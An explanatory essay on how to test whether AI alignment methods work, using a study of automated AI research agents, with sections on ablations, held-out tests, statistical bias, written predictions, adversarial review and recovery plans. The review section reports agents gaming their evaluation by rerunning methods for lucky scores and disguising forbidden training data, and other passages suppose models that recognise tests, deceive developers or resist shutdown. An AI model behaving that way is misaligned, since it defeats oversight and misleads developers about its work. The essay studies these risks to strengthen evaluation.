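An ablation removes one part of a method at a time to show what each part contributes. Chen and colleagues ablated the system that ran their AI researchers, using sycophancy as the test. Without the shared forum where the agents read one another's results, the best score fell from 23.3% to 17.1% of the possible improvement. Without the initial review of earlier research, it fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Removing internet access made no detectable difference. Each version ran only once, and the scores of the two complete systems in these comparisons differed by six points, about as much as the forum seemed to contribute.

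An ablation measures how much a part of a method contributes when used with current models. A monitor that catches nothing today could be the part that matters most once a model can deceive. Ablations are therefore better for finding out why a method works than for deciding which safeguards to remove.

Held-out tests are more trustworthy when someone else chooses them. This is especially important when many methods are tried, because the winner will usually have been lucky. Suppose 150 methods are equally good and each measured score has random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best score will typically be about 8 points too high. Chen and colleagues warn of this bias in their own results, which compare human ideas with the best of about 150 methods. They hid one benchmark from the agents, then used it to choose among the leading methods. Since that choice could also favour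 a lucky method, they did a final check with an automated audit that they had not used to choose the method.

A method can also pass each test separately and still make a model worse. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly reduced a model's ability to follow instructions, but their test was too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods passed, yet the measured score fell in all ten cases, in five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. If these changes were only independent noise, all ten scores would fall about once in 1,000 times, so the methods probably made the models somewhat worse at following instructions.

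Held-out tests can cover new tasks, new attacks and larger models, but not abilities that no existing model has. A more capable model may also recognise a test and behave well for that reason. A good result is then weaker evidence of how the model would act elsewhere, however unfamiliar the test is to the model's developers.

Written predictions make it harder to explain away a failure. Before each training run, Chen and colleagues required their agents to write a short paper describing the method and the reasons for it, and they froze the text before any results arrived. This stopped the agents from revising their reasons to fit the results, but the papers did not have to predict a score. Before training a larger model, a developer could also write down how often they expect it to lie or resist shutdown, and what result would count against the method.

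A series of correct predictions for larger and larger models is the most direct evidence that a method will work on the next one, but it is slow to collect. After five successes in a row, the failure rate for each new model could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even this calculation assumes that the next model resembles the last five, and the first model able to deceive its developers would differ from them in that respect.

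Adversarial review gives people a reason to look for flaws. In the study by Chen and colleagues, one AI monitor checked each agent's code against the rules, and another compared the code with the written description. A later check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score. Some agents had also tried to disguise forbidden training data. The researchers say their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, so the low rate may not apply to agents that try harder. Reviewers who find nothing have shown that the method withstands the attacks they could think of. A more capable model might think of others, which is a reason to let the strongest available models join the review, provided somebody can check the flaws they report.

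Finally, developers can write out the safety argument, with each assumption and the evidence for it. A reply to the forum user who worried about false solutions set a reasonable standard for this. Developers should make a positive case that the method works, rather than rely on nobody seeing how it would fail. They should also make a case that a failure would be recoverable if the first case missed something important.

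When a model is more capable than any tested, the evidence that the method works comes from weaker models, so the case that developers could recover from a failure becomes more important. Developers can rehearse parts of the recovery beforehand, for example by timing how long they take to notice a planted fault and restore an earlier version. A rehearsal shows that they can stop a model that doesn't resist. To claim they could stop one that resists, they need some limit on what it can do, such as which computers it can reach, that would hold even if its training had failed.
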